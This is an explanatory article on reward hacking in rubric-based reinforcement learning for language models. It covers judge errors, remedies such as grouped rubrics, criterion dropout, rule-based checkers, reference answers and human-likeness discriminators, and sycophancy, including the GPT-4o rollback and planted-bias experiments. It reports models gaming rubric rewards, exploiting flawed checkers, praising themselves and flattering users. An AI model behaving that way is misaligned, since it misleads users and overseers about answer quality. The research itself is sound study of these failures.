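Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose 16 responses are equally good, but the judge wrongly credits two of them with an extra criterion, so they score 0.6 and the others 0.5. The two get an $A_i$ of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. Because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards, an error worth 0.01 instead of 0.1 would give the same values, so even a tiny error determines what the model learns when responses are otherwise equal.

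Random errors in the judge's scores would mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts. But if the same thing misleads the judge every time, such as a heading that names a topic the answer never discusses, the errors all push the model in the same direction.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a rising rubric score comes from such errors. In most of their experiments, they trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using rubrics for about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. Some runs used rewards from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used rewards from a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same responses, but its verdicts were not used in training.

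Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check. They then calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\, N_t\, J_t}{\sum w\, N_t}$$

The sums run over all criteria and test prompts. $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N_t$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $J_t$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

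| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with the panel before training | Wrong credits before training, as a share of all verdicts | New credits that the panel rejects during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
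| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In the medical run with the weak judge, that judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. By the end, the panel rejected about two thirds of what the model seemed to have just learned. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, so training a larger model didn't help.

Part of the rise from 39% to 65% could come from noise, because a judge's verdicts vary a little from one check to the next. As the model runs out of real improvements to make, this noise accounts for more of the new credits. But noise can't explain why the model got worse with the weak judge on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the model was still improving at the last check, when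 it reached 0.316.

The panel's verdicts can be wrong. Its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, with a macro-F1 of about 0.8. They may also make some of the same mistakes as the training judges. Both training judges and one panel member are OpenAI models. Requiring all three members to reject a criterion makes the estimate conservative. The researchers trained only one model in each setting, so the variation between runs is unknown.

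GPT-5.4 also described what had gone wrong in each of 53,447 wrong credits. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the response met only part of a criterion, for instance when it gave a dose but not the required daily maximum. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response had left out or only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of what the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions, so a better judge seems to make the same kinds of errors less often.

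### The same judges without the rubric

For the medical model trained with the strong judge, the panel members compared its responses with the original model's, both with and without the rubric. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on five qualities:

| Quality | Change after training |
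|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

A stronger training judge reduced this damage too. Across all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to what the rubrics leave out. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required a judge to verify that something was true or absent. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but it is very hard for them to list every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of containment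 criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of verification criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its responses became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers didn't train a model on rubrics with more penalties to see whether the damage disappeared.

Judges without a rubric aren't a neutral standard either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeats the comparison with another small model, Qwen3-4B, and two judges. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

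| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges rated the medical answers worse and the writing better after rubric training. They disagreed almost completely on the science answers, so a study using only one judge would have reached a confident conclusion that the other judge's ratings contradicted.

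### Grouping criteria so that trivial points can't pay for an omission

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to rewards that sum separate criteria, because a model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy extras. The paper tests this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer that drops its main advice and mentions one more item therefore scores higher than the original.

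The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its weight only if the response meets every criterion in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$. Suppose a group contains three criteria of weight 1: the right decision about going to hospital, which the model makes 20% of the time, and two routine reminders, each of which it includes half the time. If these are independent, the group contributes $3 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.15$ on average before dividing by the total weight. Always including one of the reminders would add 0.15, while making the right decision 70% of the time would add 0.375. Under a plain sum, each change would add 0.5, although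 the reminder is far easier to learn.

ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if, for instance, the response delays urgent care. The paper reports two scores on HealthBench. Coverage, the kind of score that training raises, uses the detailed criteria for each case. Appropriateness measures whether the response makes the right decision for the particular patient, using physicians' criteria held back from training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the responses on both sets of criteria.

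| Training of Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria summed | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria summed, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers were hardly more appropriate, so length alone isn't the problem. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score recovered slightly more, which suggests that strict grouping isn't essential as long as the model isn't rewarded for each criterion separately.

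All of these models still scored far below the untrained one on appropriateness. ProRubric adds up the group scores, so extra material can still raise the total, and the model trained with it wrote answers about three times as long as the untrained model's. The paper and Mahmoud and colleagues are probably both partly right, because adding up scores encourages a model to collect easy points, and without penalties it loses nothing by doing so.

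Putting every criterion into one group would remove this trade completely, but it would give the model less to learn from. In about two thirds of cases, all the sampled responses that GRPO compared earned the same reward, so there was no difference to learn from. The same could happen with an all-or-nothing reward for the toast.

For medical advice, SFT on example responses published with the same rubrics worked better than rewarding this model's own responses. It raised appropriateness to 66.3, the highest in the paper. But it also lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 59.5% on medical exam questions and from 41.1% to 36.0% on a set of hard science questions.

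### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make the rubric a less predictable target. At each training step, they remove a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria before calculating the reward. All responses to that prompt in that step are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards remain comparable.

On average, this doesn't change which responses the reward favours, but it adds noise. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the variance of response $i$'s advantage over its group, before GRPO rescales it, is:

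$$f(1-f)\sum_k (w_k\, \delta_{k,i})^2$$

Here $\delta_{k,i}$ is the response's result on criterion $k$ minus the group's average. Suppose a response is ahead of its group by 1 point and $f$ is 0.5. The variance is 0.25 if the whole lead comes from one criterion, but 0.025 if ten criteria contribute 0.1 each. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gives a much noisier signal than an all-round improvement, so the model should learn the trick more slowly. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

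They used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, grade responses to separate benchmarks. These are its scores for their largest model, Qwen3-8B:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late in training | Science, best | Science, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
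| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but hardly changed the best score. In science, stopping the ordinary run near step 200 would have saved about 17 points, while dropout saved 7. A developer who can occasionally run a stronger judge would do better to stop early, and could also use dropout.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because, if each has a 50% chance of dropping out, both members of a pair disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50% and gave better results in both domains at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most was worse than making no change (27.0 against 28.2 in medicine), perhaps because those are the criteria the model is learning to exploit. The evidence comes from one run per setting, and dropping half the criteria didn't help the smallest model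 in medicine.

### Checking by rule where possible

Another remedy is to move some of the grading from the judge to a program, which isn't swayed by a confident tone. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, tested this on questions about images, most of which have known answers. These questions are used here as a stand-in for chat.

For criteria with an exact answer, a language model copies the relevant value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct answer. The language model isn't shown the correct answer, so it can't supply it when the response doesn't. An AI judge assesses only the remaining criteria. A response gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

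To test the checker, the researchers built 1,000 bad responses, including some that worked through the problem but gave no final answer and some written to trick the checker. The checker wrongly credited 11.5% of the responses with no final answer, compared with 15.1% without the program. For the responses written to trick it, the rate was 18.0% with the program and 21.2% without. The program reduces errors, but a language model still has to read the response first, and a bad response can mislead it at that stage.

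Models trained this way averaged 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points higher across 15 benchmarks than models rewarded only for the final answer. For chat, the method depends on how much of a response has an exact answer. A program can count the words in a wedding toast, or check the dates in a biography if someone supplies the correct ones, but it can't replace the judge in assessing warmth.

### Another model's answer as the key

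A judge can also compare responses with a reference answer, which is someone else's response used in place of the missing answer key. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write the references and told the judges to check each response's facts against them. Average agreement with human choices rose from 72.3% with a standard prompt to 79.1%. Weak judges gained the most. Agreement rose from 60.1% to 77.5% for Llama 3 8B, but by less than a point for Llama 3.1 70B, which started at 85.2%. References did little without clear instructions for using them. An existing prompt with little such guidance reached 73.3% agreement when the judges wrote their own references and 74.0% when they used GPT-4o's. The researchers' own prompt reached 73.7% without references, so most of the gain came from combining a reference with explicit guidance.

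They then used references in training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 60,000 of them for about $40, and they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these references. They had the resulting model judge its own new responses, with or without the references, and used DPO to train it on its choices.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| SFT on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| SFT, then judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 |
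| SFT, then judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 |

References helped, but less than SFT or self-judging did. Both benchmarks use AI judges, so some of the gain may come from sounding more like a model those judges prefer.

The method also passes on the reference's faults. If the reference gives a wrong date, a correct response looks wrong. The judge is also instructed to discourage material that goes beyond the reference, which would penalize a good idea missing from DeepSeek-V3's reference. This matters much more for a toast than for a coding question. With Qwen2.5, references helped a lot with coding and mathematics and less with creative tasks.

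### Human writing as the key

Damani and colleagues use human responses differently. Their method, VARL, multiplies a correctness check by a measure of likeness to human work:

$$R = \mathbb{1}(\text{passes the check}) \times D(y)$$

$D(y)$ is an estimate, made by a second model called the discriminator, of the probability that a person wrote response $y$. The discriminator keeps training alongside the first model, so a trick that exploits its errors doesn't work for long. Because the terms are multiplied, a response that fails the check gets zero reward even if it looks human-written.

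If people write responses with some feature at a rate $\rho$ and the model does so at a rate $\pi$, the best possible discriminator gives:

$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

Suppose 2% of human stories open with rain, but 38% of the model's do. A rainy opening then gets $0.02/0.40 = 0.05$, and any other opening gets $0.98/1.60 \approx 0.61$. The model can raise its reward by opening with rain less often, until its rate matches the human rate and both values reach 0.5. VARL therefore directly discourages repetition, which a judge that reads one response at a time can't do.

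Damani and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for passing tests fixed faulty programs by rewriting them. VARL raised the share of working repairs from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as those people make. In a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, whereas training on the checker alone led the model to exploit the flaw.

They also tried VARL on stories, which have no equivalent of the tests, so they used an AI judge's preference instead, with popular Reddit stories as the human examples. The model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, according to a different, stronger judge. Its stories were also more varied than those of a model trained only on the first judge's preference.

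In the repair task, training on human likeness alone produced small edits but didn't improve accuracy, much like SFT on the human repairs. A biography with an invented birth date would also pass as human-written, so human likeness can guide style only alongside a separate check for factual accuracy.

### Signals from inside the model

A developer can also look for a signal in the model's own probabilities. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the prompt, had the model write responses, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric:

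$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\right]$$

The values are averages per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing with it. No judge is involved, and the model's own interpretation of how to satisfy the rubric takes the place of the key.

In all four main runs, $\Delta$ rose and fell with the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and it peaked within 100 steps of when they did. The weak judge's scores were highest at or near the end of training, so they couldn't be used to detect the decline in the panel's scores. A developer could therefore use $\Delta$ to decide when to stop training without an expensive panel. But $\Delta$ follows the panel's scores on the rubric, and the same panel preferred the original model when it judged without the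 rubric, so $\Delta$ can't be used to detect problems the rubric leaves out.

Mahmoud and colleagues used $\Delta$ only to monitor training. It would be easy to game as a reward, because a model could bring $\Delta$ to zero by ignoring the rubric in its prompt, without improving. Rewards based on internal features could have a similar problem. For instance, a developer might penalize activity in the "toxic persona" feature that OpenAI's researchers found in GPT-4o, as a proxy for judging the model's conduct. That feature distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones when no training had targeted it, but a model trained to suppress it might learn to behave just as badly without activating it.

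### Sycophancy

People often like to hear that they are right, so a user who is wrong may prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

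Shapira and colleagues' covariance formula shows how this could happen without anyone removing the old safeguard. If a share $s$ of responses endorse a user's false belief, the covariance of endorsement $g$ with reward $r$ is:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g, r) = s(1-s)\left(\bar r_{\text{endorse}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

The bars denote average rewards. Suppose endorsing a false belief scores 0.1 lower than correcting it on the main reward, but 0.2 higher on thumbs-up ratings. If the developer adds the ratings with a weight of 0.4, the difference is $-0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = -0.02$, and training still discourages sycophancy. Raising the weight to 0.6 changes the difference to $+0.02$, so training encourages sycophancy instead.

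OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company changed several things at once and published no experiment that separates their effects. OpenAI explains more clearly why testing didn't stop the release. Offline evaluations and trials with users looked good, while some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. No test before the launch measured sycophancy specifically.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide more controlled evidence by planting a known bias in the reward. One AI judge scores a response against the rubric. A second adds 0.5 if the response contains a chosen feature: certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, or praise for itself. The researchers still have the first judge's score, so they can see when the reward diverges from the quality of the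 answers.

Qwen3-4B exploited the bonus in six of eight runs. On a set of instruction-following tasks, it began doing so at step 116 for the chosen words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. The model began exploiting a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good responses. Early in that training, the chosen words were slightly more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones, while the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses. A bias towards flattery would therefore be easy to find if warmth usually accompanies good answers.

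Of the four features, phrases of blessing come closest to a flattering tone. The model never exploited them on the instruction-following tasks, but it did on health questions. Ordinary training raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for blessings raised it only to 43.2, so the bias removed nearly all of the improvement. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. Blessing a user differs from endorsing a false belief, and a bonus of 0.5 may be much larger than the biases of a real judge. Still, the experiment shows that rewarding pleasant phrases can stop a model from learning to give better answers.

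The damage could easily have gone unnoticed on a general benchmark. After training on the instruction-following tasks, the model with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following test, versus 33.3 for the model trained without it. But on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares chat responses, the model with the bonus scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5.
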